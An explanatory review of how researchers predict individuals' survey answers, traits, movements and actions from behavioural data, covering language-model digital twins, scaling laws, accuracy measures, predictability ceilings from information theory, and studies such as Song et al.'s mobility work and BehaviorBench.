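# Predicting an individual's responses from behavioural data: accuracy, data and model size

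## What does it mean to predict a person's responses, and how is success measured?

Predicting an individual's responses means estimating what a particular person will answer, choose or do from a record of their past behaviour. Psychologists, pollsters, marketers and builders of recommendation systems have worked on versions of this problem. Many researchers now approach it with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of text.

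*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on current issues. The same people then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American life and attitudes. The researchers gave a language model one person's interview transcript and asked it how that person had answered a given survey question. The transcript does not always contain the answer. For example, one question is about having a supervisor at work, and a participant might mention only being enrolled in school. The model can infer from general knowledge that a full-time student is unlikely to have a job, and so unlikely to have a supervisor.

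The transcript is behavioural data, meaning any record of what a person did, said or chose, such as clicks, purchases, locations, messages, survey answers or interviews. The supervisor question is the target response, the answer, choice or action that the model must predict and has not seen. To keep target responses out of the model's input, Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey item with an interview question and dropped 27 survey items that were too close to something the interviewer had asked. Even so, the answer to about one scored item in ten appears in the interview, and the interview gives some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model has little evidence except how people in general tend to answer.

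### What the model has to predict

The target of prediction can be a single survey answer or a personality trait, which is scored from many answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. Each of the five trait scores combines twelve items, so an error on one item can cancel an error on another, which can't happen when the target is a single answer.

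*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) defines predicting a person's next action in a sequence as estimating P(a_t | h_t), the probability of action a at step t given the history h of earlier actions and the rewards that followed them. Many of its examples are laboratory games in which a participant repeatedly chooses among options that pay out at different rates. The paper also tests predictions of later life outcomes, which come long after the recorded data. For these it uses an American panel survey with six waves between 1986 and 2019. Models predict a respondent's 2019 answers from the earlier waves, the last of which took place eight years before, in 2011.

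All four targets can be predicted for one person or for a group, and the literature often doesn't distinguish between the two. A pollster's model may correctly estimate that support for a policy is 60% without identifying a single supporter. In the survey task in Ziems and colleagues, the model predicts the distribution of answers within a demographic group of at least 30 respondents. Individual-level accuracy is a stricter standard that measures how closely the predictions match each person's responses.

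*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes a simple test of whether a score measures individual prediction. The test randomly reassigns the predictions for one question among the participants. This preserves the average and spread of the predictions but matches them to the wrong people. If a score stays the same after the shuffle, it doesn't measure individual prediction. By that standard, most published work on simulated respondents doesn't measure it either. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used such predictions. Of these, 35 checked only average answers, 11 went no further than the distribution of answers, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

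### Learning from many people, then turning to one

No single person leaves enough data to train a capable model from scratch. *Models of Individuals*, a Stanford course lecture by Joon Sung Park, describes the usual solution, which is to build a central model of a population and then quickly adjust it to the individual. Recommendation systems did this long before language models. They find users whose past ratings resemble the target user's and suggest what those users liked.

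In a neural network, the central model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's capacity, and large language models have billions. Training repeats one small step a vast number of times. The model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm compares them with what did come next and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the true continuation would have received a higher probability. A model trained this way on text learns regularities such as the one about students and supervisors. A behaviour model learns in much the same way from the activity logs of many users, and predicts a user's next actions or later outcomes.

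The simpler of the two main ways to tailor a model's predictions to an individual is to include the person's record in the prompt with the question, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. History length is the amount of one person's past behaviour that the model receives. A digital twin is a language model that is given one real person's data and instructed to respond as that person would.

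The other way is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on data for a particular task or population and, unlike prompting, changes its parameters. A model could be fine-tuned on a single person's record, but the shortage of data is again a problem, and the better-known experiments fine-tune on other people. Park and colleagues tuned a model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on participants whose answers were not used in training. Such a model has an advantage over a prompted twin because its training included other people's answers to the question being tested. Any difference in accuracy between the two may therefore partly reflect the data each had available.

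### Loss and scaling laws

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss for one response is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true response. If that probability was 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 3.0, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The loss for a whole test is the average over all its responses.

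As models and datasets grow, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. The general form used most often comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, which for text means the number of tokens (words or pieces of words).
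- A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model. Even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor.
- B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a finite sample for a finite time.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from their training runs. A and B set the size of each penalty, while a and b set how fast it shrinks.
- E is the irreducible error, which remains however large N and D become.

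Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a is 0.3. Using ten times as many parameters then multiplies the first penalty by 10^–0.3, or almost exactly one half. Halving it again takes another factor of ten. E stays the same, so once both penalties are small compared with E, further scaling brings almost no improvement. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that in this limit of very large training budgets, all configurations end up about equally good.

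For text, E corresponds to the inherent unpredictability of the next word. For people, it depends on what information the model receives. E is higher for a model that receives only a respondent's age and sex than for one that also receives a two-hour interview, because the interview provides information that age and sex don't. The formula has no variable for history length. D counts training data, nearly all of it about other people, while a longer record of the target person mainly lowers E. Adding users, adding parameters and lengthening histories are therefore separate ways to improve predictions, and a large gain from one is little indication of what the others would achieve.

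Scaling laws also deserve some caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that the formula assumes N and D do not interact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may break down beyond the observed range. Some versions also omit the floor. Ziems and colleagues, for example, fit a straight line between the logarithm of loss and the logarithm of computing power. This implies that loss approaches zero as computing power grows, which is impossible for a target with any randomness.

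Lower loss also does not necessarily mean more correct answers. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while a wrong option stays at 0.5, the loss drops from 1.61 to 0.92, but the model's top guess is still wrong. Ziems and colleagues therefore fit a second curve, which predicts accuracy from loss, before drawing conclusions about how useful larger models will be.

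### The measures

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of responses that the model gets exactly right. This share means little without a baseline, which is the score a method gets with little or no personal information. On the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time.

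Mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and response, suits numerical scales. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a kind of accuracy by dividing the error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the model predicts 6, this accuracy is 0.833, whereas an exact-match score would be zero. Random answers score 0.629 in the paper's data, so 70% is close to guessing on this measure, though it would be respectable as an exact-match score.

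A model can also score well on this kind of error measure by placing everyone near the middle of the scale, since most people are there. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore report errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high trait scores. They found that models often predicted values close to the middle for people at the extremes, whom a personal model ought to identify.

Correlation runs from –1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It can be computed across people for one question, which measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher than others, or across questions for one person, which measures how well it predicts which questions that person will answer higher. A high correlation across questions is much easier to achieve. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that children deserve kindness than that taxes should double, so a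 model that predicts each question's average answer will correlate well with nearly anyone. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) computed both and found the correlation across questions consistently higher. Peng and colleagues point out that their own correlations run across people while those of Park and colleagues run across questions, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. One way to remove the effect of shared averages, used by Ahn and colleagues, is to subtract each question's average answer from both predictions and responses before computing the correlation.

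Correlation can also improve while error stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model with full records predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. That helps someone choosing whom to contact first, but it doesn't bring the predictions any closer to the actual answers.

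Rare yes-or-no outcomes need another measure. If 5% of a sample will lose their jobs next year, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of the people who will. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who lost a job than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so a model can have a high AUC even when its stated probabilities are badly off. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) treats one minus AUC as the error and fits a curve that falls towards a floor as training data grow.

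### One result, four ways to report it

A model's score depends heavily on the choice of measure. In an invented example, the most common answer to each survey question is right 60% of the time, and a model that has each person's record is right 72% of the time. When the same people retake the survey two weeks later, they repeat their own answers 80% of the time, because moods shift and some answers were half-guesses. Researchers use this test-retest consistency as a practical ceiling on accuracy. Dividing the model's accuracy by it gives the normalised accuracy, which here is 90%.

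| Way of reporting | Calculation for the model | Model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | as scored | 72% | 60% |
| Normalised accuracy | 72 / 80 | 90% | 75% |
| Gain over the baseline | 72 – 60 | 12 points | 0 points |
| Share of the available gap closed | (72 – 60) / (80 – 60) | 60% | 0% |

All the figures in the table are correct, but "90% as accurate as the person" can make the task sound closer to finished than it is, because a method that uses no information about the person already scores 75% on the same scale. For individual prediction, the share of the gap closed is probably the least misleading of the four measures, because it excludes accuracy that comes from what everyone has in common. However, it is unstable when the gap is narrow. With a baseline of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one extra point closes half the gap. It also depends on which baseline the researcher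 picks. If demographics alone reached 66% in the example, the same model would have gained six points and closed 43% of the remaining gap.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In the survey data of Park and colleagues, the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and participants gave the same answer again 79.5% of the time, so the baseline's normalised accuracy is 75%. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports the normalised figure for which an earlier analysis of the same participants became known: the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper puts raw accuracy beside the retest figure in its main text and gives the normalised values in a supplementary table. When Ahn and colleagues rescored a well-known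 set of digital twins, the baseline of predicting the average answer for everyone outperformed the language model, reaching 92.6% of retest accuracy compared with 89.0%.

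## How predictable can a person be at all?

Test-retest consistency sets a practical ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict survey answers. For behaviour that leaves a continuous log, such as movement, researchers can estimate a ceiling from the log alone. The method comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### From entropy to a maximum accuracy

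Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next item in a sequence is. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a person has N options and takes each equally often, the entropy is log2 N, so 64 equally likely places give six bits. If the person prefers some options to others, the entropy is lower:

S = –Σ p_j log2 p_j

Here p_j is the share of the time that the person chooses option j, and the sum runs over all the options.

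Order can lower entropy further. Someone who always alternates between a day at home and a day in the office spends half her days in each place, so the formula gives one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. But her location yesterday determines her location today, so the entropy of the sequence, given its past, is zero. Context can have a similar effect. If she instead goes to the office on weekdays and stays at home at weekends, knowing the day of the week removes all the uncertainty. On average, extra information never raises entropy.

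Fano's inequality turns entropy into a maximum accuracy. Suppose the best possible predictor is right with probability P. To learn what the person really chose, an observer who has the prediction still needs to know whether it was right, which is worth H(P) = –P log2 P – (1–P) log2(1–P) bits. When it was wrong, which happens in a fraction 1–P of cases, the observer also needs to know which of the other N–1 options the person took. That is worth at most log2(N–1) bits. The entropy can't exceed the total, so the highest accuracy compatible with an entropy of S is the P that solves

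S = H(P) + (1–P) log2(N–1)

P has no neat formula, but we can find it by trial and error. For S = 0.8 bits and N = 50, log2 49 is 5.61. The right-hand side is 0.47 + 0.56 = 1.03 at P = 0.90, which is too high, and 0.29 + 0.28 = 0.57 at P = 0.95, which is too low. At P = 0.925 it is 0.384 + 0.421 = 0.805, which is close enough to 0.8. No predictor with the same information can be right much more than 92.5% of the time. The number of options makes little difference if the entropy stays the same, since the ceiling is 91.4% for 22 options and 93.0% for 76.

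The best achievable accuracy may be much lower than the figure given by Fano's formula, which describes the most favourable case, where one option dominates at every step and the remaining uncertainty is spread evenly over all the others. Someone who is completely predictable for a fifth of the day and otherwise tosses a coin between two places also has an average entropy of 0.8 bits, but the best predictor of her location is right only 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). An entropy of 0.8 bits is compatible with a best accuracy anywhere from 60% to about 92.5%.

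### People who try to be random

With two options the formula reduces to S = H(P). A perfectly random player has an entropy of one bit per choice, and nobody can predict such a player correctly more than half the time. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, built machines to play matching pennies, a game in which both sides secretly choose heads or tails and one side wins if the choices match. The machines exploited people's failure to choose perfectly at random.

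*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes software versions of both machines. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the opponent had won or lost the play before last, whether they had then repeated or switched their choice, and whether they had won or lost the last play. For each situation, it stored what the opponent had done the last two times it arose. If the opponent had repeated both times or switched both times, the machine predicted they would do the same again. Otherwise it chose at random. The whole model of the opponent took up 16 bits of memory. Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations but kept a longer tally for each, and followed the tally more strictly where it had recently been winning.

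Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. That is only 53.3%, but luck is not a plausible explanation over so many plays. By Fano's inequality, the players' choices carried at most 0.997 bits each. People therefore played almost at random, yet a machine built from relays could still beat them. Shannon's simpler machine then beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games, and simulations by Breazu and colleagues gave nearly the same score. Modern programs do better. Tian and colleagues' program, which estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning and revises the estimate after every play, beat 27 of 30 volunteers. No program can expect to do better than a draw against someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

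Some of the patterns are common to nearly everyone. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes a 1937 American radio series that invited listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist on the programme, noticed that he could predict listeners' guesses without knowing anything about the individual guesser. When he asked people to invent a sequence of heads and tails, 78% started with heads. Listeners also sent in HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT.

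### The 93% figure

Everyday movement is far from random. The best-known estimate of how predictable it can be comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010), which used three months of billing records from a mobile-phone carrier. Each call placed the user near one tower, which covered about three square kilometres on average. From roughly ten million customers, the study selected 50,000 who had visited more than two locations and used their phones at least once every two hours on average. It treated each person's record as an hourly sequence of towers.

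The researchers calculated entropy in three ways. Counting only the number of towers a person visited gave a typical value of about six bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Including how often the person visited each tower lowered the value, and including the order of visits as well lowered it to 0.8 bits. Fano's inequality then gave a ceiling on prediction accuracy of about 93% for the typical user, and no user's ceiling was below 80%. With visit frequencies alone, the typical ceiling was only about 30%, so much of the predictability lies in the order of the visits. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres had the same ceiling as people who stayed within about ten, although the researchers had expected frequent travellers to be harder to predict. Age and sex made no difference either.

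The 93% figure is a theoretical upper limit, and nobody had predicted anyone's location that accurately. Song and colleagues wrote that "making explicit predictions on user whereabouts is beyond our goals here". The title of Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), leaves out this distinction. The paper does test one simple rule, which guesses that a person is at the tower they visit most at that hour of the week. The rule was right about 70% of the time overall and about 90% at night. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the most visited tower from the same records they used to score the rule.

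Those records also lacked a location for about 70% of a typical user's hours, which leaves about four sightings for each hour of the week. Song and colleagues estimated the missing entropy by extrapolation. They tested the method on 100 people with complete hourly records and dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps. The 93% is therefore an estimated upper bound for heavy phone users, at the resolution of a phone tower.

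### How the task changes the ceiling

*Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) used much finer data. The phones of 454 students at the Technical University of Denmark logged their location every 15 minutes, usually to within about 20 metres, for between three months and a year. The researchers first tried to predict which 50-metre square a student would be in 15 minutes later. The upper limit on accuracy was about 95%. A model that predicted the student's most frequent next location from the current square was right about 70% of the time, but so was always predicting that the student would stay put. The two methods' scores were almost perfectly correlated across students, so the model did little more than predict that students would stay where they were.

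When the researchers instead asked where a student would go next, ignoring time spent staying put, the upper limit on accuracy fell to 68%. The same kind of model was right about 40% of the time. A better model that also used the time of day was right less than 45% of the time, and adding calls, texts and nearby Bluetooth devices hardly helped.

Accuracy also depends on resolution. It rose when the researchers enlarged the squares to 500 metres and then to five kilometres, because small movements no longer counted. It fell when they lengthened the time step to an hour, because the students had more time to leave. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues studied 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and found a ceiling of 88%. Their simple models were right 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of trajectory. But the target, as Cuttone and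 colleagues point out, was the county in which someone ended the day, which is usually easy to predict.

New places set a separate limit. Every fourth or fifth stop the Danish students made was at a place not previously in their record. They kept finding about four new places a week, with no sign of slowing over the year, and visited about 70% of their places only once. A model that chooses from a list of past locations misses every first visit, so its accuracy on the next-place task can't exceed 75% to 80%. Even predicting whether the next stop would be a new place was difficult. The best model identified 65% of new places, but 70% of its new-place predictions were wrong. Students have irregular timetables and may explore more than older people, so these numbers probably understate how predictable the general population is.

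The ceiling also depends on what else the predictor knows. In the spring of 2018, researchers asked students at the University of Trento, in Italy, what they were doing, where they were and whom they were with. They asked every half hour for two weeks and every two hours for two more, then calculated Fano ceilings for the 156 students with usable records.

| Information available to the predictor | Activity | Location | Company |
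|---|---|---|---|
| How often the student gave each answer | 45% | 65% | 67% |
| The order of past answers as well | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Answer frequencies, plus the time and the student's other two current answers | 96% | 97% | 97% |

In the last row, the predictor of students' locations used their answers about what they were doing at that same moment, so the row does not describe a forecast. Someone who is shopping, for example, is usually in a shop. The figures are also probably too high. Most students gave between 400 and 1,000 answers, which is few to divide among all the combinations of time, activity and company, and a combination that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable. The researchers also copied each two-hourly answer four times to match the half-hourly ones, which adds repetition to the sequences. The direction of the effect is still believable. Students' own descriptions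 of where they were, such as "library", raised the ceiling for activity from 45% to 92%, whereas coarse GPS positions, which lack the meaning of such labels, raised it only to 70%.

The limit that Song and colleagues call fundamental applies to predictions based only on a person's past locations. Someone who also had access to the person's calendar could exceed it.

Even when the upper limit on predictability is high, a model may also need little of a person's own history to predict their behaviour. Mollgaard, Lehmann and Mathiesen (2016), in *General human activity patterns*, recorded whether each of 638 students was calling, texting, moving or near other participants in every quarter of an hour. Using the student's previous 45 minutes and statistics pooled over all students, they correctly predicted 71% of the activity and 85% of the inactivity in the next quarter of an hour. Statistics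 from the student's own past gave only marginally better results. Pooled data work here because the predictions are about general kinds of activity, and someone who is moving now, for example, will probably still be moving shortly. Pooled data would be much less useful for predicting which building a student was heading for.

### People's own inconsistency

A person may answer the same question differently when a survey is repeated. Her view may be the same, but she misreads the question, or her view falls between two options and she picks a different one each time (measurement noise). She may have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot (indecision). Or her view may have changed since the last survey (real change), for instance because she lost her job or heard a good argument.

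A single retest can't separate noise, indecision and real change, but several retests at different intervals can help. Noise and indecision make answers change back and forth even between surveys a day apart, while real change builds up over months and tends to last. Noise is hard to tell from indecision, but asking the same question in several wordings, or asking people how sure they are, gives some indication.

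Even if nobody changes, test-retest consistency is not an upper bound on accuracy. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.8 each time she is asked, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers agree if both are "yes" (0.64) or both are "no" (0.04), so her consistency is 68%. A model that always predicts "yes" for her is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118% (80/68). The model predicts better than her earlier answer does because it always picks her more likely response, while her earlier answer has a 20% chance of being "no".

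More generally, if p is the probability of a person's most likely answer, her consistency (the probability that she gives the same answer twice) lies between p² and p. An average consistency of r therefore allows a best possible accuracy anywhere between r and √r. For the 79.5% that Park and colleagues measured on the General Social Survey, this range is 79.5% to 89.2%. The lower end applies if every answer is either completely fixed or an even toss-up, and the upper end applies if every answer varies a little around one clear favourite. A model that matched the retest figure might therefore be at the limit already, or almost ten points below it. Similarly, if two sittings of a test correlate at 0.64, a perfect prediction of everyone's stable score would correlate with either sitting at 0.80.

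Memory biases the estimate in the other direction. People who remember their previous answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes an answer they chose almost at random look like a settled opinion.

Retest consistency also falls when a participant's circumstances or views change between surveys. If a model predicts a survey from an interview held the same day, later changes don't affect its accuracy. If it must predict a later survey, those changes can reduce its accuracy, but some are foreseeable. For example, a student who starts a job next Monday will soon answer differently when asked whether she has a supervisor at work. Repeating her earlier answer would give the wrong prediction, but a model with access to her messages could get it right.

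*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) divides the gap between a prediction and an outcome into errors in measuring the inputs, errors in measuring the outcome, the model's failure to capture the true relationship, and randomness that no knowledge could remove. Only the randomness is a permanent limit, and nobody can measure it directly because it is what would remain if the other errors were all zero. In a retest, measurement noise is an error in measuring the outcome, and better questions would reduce it. Foreseeable change is missing input. Indecision could be missing input or randomness, because an answer that looks random may depend on something the person read that morning. Test-retest consistency is best understood as the accuracy of one rather good predictor, the person's previous answer, and other predictors may be more accurate.

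### Information that no record contains

Life outcomes also depend on events and circumstances that never enter people's records. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated this with families from a long-running American study of children born around 2000. Entrants to an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, had tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey variables collected up to the age of nine, and the best model explained only 19% of the variation. The researchers conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far better or worse than predicted. The lead interviewer for each family did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

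Lundberg and colleagues start from an exact decomposition. Imagine sorting children into groups whose records are identical on every variable. The best prediction for anyone in a group is the group's average outcome, E(Y|X), where Y is the outcome and X is the record. The expected squared error of a model f is then

E[(Y – f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) – E(Y|X))²]

The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. It is the irreducible error for that task and corresponds to E in the scaling-law formula. The other term, learning error, is the distance between the model's prediction and the group's true average. It includes the error due to finite model size and finite training data.

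The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One is that some causes arise after the record ends. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She later dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and in the term his reported grades covered, he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered.

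Other causes existed early enough to be measured, but no survey covered them. Lola, for example, was predicted to get 3.04 but got 3.75. When she was small and her mother was struggling, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents let the family use their address so that she could attend a better school.

Finally, a survey question may cover the right topic too crudely. Hennessey, at nine, said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. The interview revealed physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out or called the police. A model could not distinguish her from children with merely distant mothers, and predicted an average of 2.71 when hers was 1.25.

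The researchers arrived at these explanations after the fact, from cases they chose partly because the predictions had failed. The explanations show that such causes exist, but not how much of the total error each one accounts for. The team found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing information was different in each family.

More children in the training data would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still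 have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from the 2,121 children in the competition's training data.

Yan and Rahal object to calling life outcomes hard to predict without adding "with this information", and they think that life trajectories might one day be "trivial to predict". Lundberg and colleagues already define irreducible error relative to the chosen variables, so the two groups disagree mostly about what will be predictable in the future. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to remain normal for life outcomes in long-running surveys, and their cases give good grounds for this. Predicting Bella's grades when she was nine would have meant predicting her father's death, and any evidence for that would have been in his medical records, not in a more detailed file on Bella.

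They allow for exceptions where the horizon is very short, such as a day, or where the past value of an outcome is a good guide to the next one. Both conditions hold for a phone's location 15 minutes from now, so it is much easier to predict than a teenager's grades six years ahead. The same person can be easy or hard to predict depending on the horizon. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now.

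## How well do logged records predict traits, next actions and later life?

Researchers have tried to predict stable traits such as personality, the next thing a person does, and major events later in life. Most of what people want to predict about each other is harder to predict than where a phone will be in 15 minutes, but easier than a teenager's grades six years ahead. Published scores range from about 12% to 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measured success.

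### Traits

The best-known early study is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel. More than 58,000 American Facebook users gave the researchers their likes (the pages, bands and products they had clicked to approve of), demographic details and results on several psychological tests. A table of users and likes is very large and nearly empty, so the researchers compressed it into about a hundred dimensions that capture which likes tend to go together. They then used ordinary regressions to predict each attribute from those dimensions.

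For attributes with two values, accuracy was measured by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.95 at telling African American users from white ones, 0.88 for gay and straight men, and 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans. A score of 0.88 means that if you took one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would rank them correctly 88% of the time, not that it labelled 88% of men correctly. Picking gay men out of the whole population is much harder. They are a small minority, so even with a modest error rate among straight men, false alarms would outnumber correct guesses.

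Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured openness was 0.43, which the researchers considered close to the questionnaire's test-retest consistency for that trait. The correlations for the other main personality traits fell further below their test-retest consistency. Even for openness, well-calibrated predictions would account for only 18% of the variation between people (0.43 squared).

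Stachl and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, used phone logs instead of Facebook likes. An app recorded about 25 million events, including calls, messages, music, app use and movement, on the phones of 624 volunteers over 30 days. They trained random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, to predict questionnaire scores. For extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, predictions correlated with the real scores at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. For agreeableness, they were hardly better than predicting the average score for everyone. Overall, a month of phone logs predicted personality about as well as a list of likes.

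Both studies trained their models on people whose questionnaire scores they already had. A language model might not need that step, because it has already learned something about how extraverts write from its training text. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this on the part of Stillwell and Kosinski's Facebook dataset that is still public. They kept 125 users who each had at least 25 posts, with typically about 870 words per person. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) each filled in the personality questionnaire both with and without the user's posts.

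On openness, GPT-4's average error with the posts was 0.50 points on a five-point scale. The main baseline, which draws a random score from the distribution found in an earlier survey of 130,000 internet users, had an error of 0.68. Most of the models' advantage over this baseline came from general patterns they had learned in how people answer, rather than from the posts. GPT-4's error without any posts was 0.58, and Gemma's was slightly lower without them (0.47) than with them (0.49).

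GPT-4 was also much less accurate for less open users. It was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user in the sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that gives everyone a high openness score will be close for most of these users but far off for those with low scores.

The main baseline, which draws scores at random, is also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw from that curve has an average error √2 times as large as always guessing the mean. A model can therefore cut the baseline's error by 29% by giving everybody the mean score. Di Cursi and colleagues did include a more demanding baseline that always predicts the population mean.

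The posts greatly reduced error in a few cases. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, its error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them. But Gemma's error was 0.57 without posts, so the text may mostly have corrected a strange default in Llama. The researchers also gave the models each person's true trait scores in place of the posts. Only GPT-4 gave answers that convincingly matched the scores, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. So part of the difficulty is answering consistently as a given personality, even when the model doesn't have to infer it. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the open models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so current models may well do better.

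### Next actions

A trait score averages over many occasions, whereas a next action is a single event in which circumstances can easily override habit. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict what people do with their own money. Its data come from Polymarket, a prediction market whose users buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. The trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can reconstruct the record of a wallet, the pseudonymous account a trader uses.

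The benchmark covers 2,000 wallets and has two tasks. In the first, which has 141,445 examples, models predict which side of a market the wallet ended up holding, for example "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate wins. In the second, which has about 1.5 million examples, they predict whether a particular trade is a purchase or a sale, and how large it is. The researchers split each task by time, so that the models predict later behaviour from earlier behaviour. They also varied the form of the evidence they gave the models. The scores with evidence in this table are for GPT-5.4, the most accurate model on both tasks.

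| Evidence given to the model | Final position | Direction of a trade |
|---|---|---|
| The market only, no history | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| The wallet's own past trades, as a raw list | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| A written summary of the wallet's past behaviour | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Relevant examples from other wallets | 71.0% | 68.9% |

A raw list works better for the other task, but a summary works better for predicting a wallet's final position because that position is the net result of all its trades in the market. Chance variation in individual trades partly cancels, much as errors on single questions cancel in a trait score, so stable habits matter more, such as usually backing the favourite or usually betting against dramatic events. A summary shows the model these habits without the details of each trade.

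The direction of a single trade depends more on the trader's current situation. The researchers removed wallets whose records implied negative holdings, so the remaining wallets could sell only what they had already bought. A raw list of trades shows that a wallet bought 200 shares yesterday and still has them, a detail missing from a summary such as "trades often and takes profits early". Consistent with this, models predicted trade direction better for wallets that made many trades per market, where the models had a longer sequence of trades to follow. Final positions were, if anything, harder to predict for wallets active in more markets.

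Some of the improvement may come from seeing how traders in general behave rather than how the individual does, since examples from other wallets helped GPT-5.4 predict final positions about as much as the wallet's own trades did. There is also some evidence that personal information helps. Accuracy on final positions fell when the researchers replaced relevant profiles with random ones, so the benefit didn't come just from a longer prompt.

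The 53% baseline is a language model given only market data, and it barely beats a coin toss. The main results don't include a simple statistical rule, such as predicting that a wallet will repeat its last action, so it's hard to know how much of the 20-point gain requires a language model. Rankings also change with the measure. GPT-5.4 was much better than Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, at predicting the direction of a trade, but Gemma had the smallest typical error of any model on trade size.

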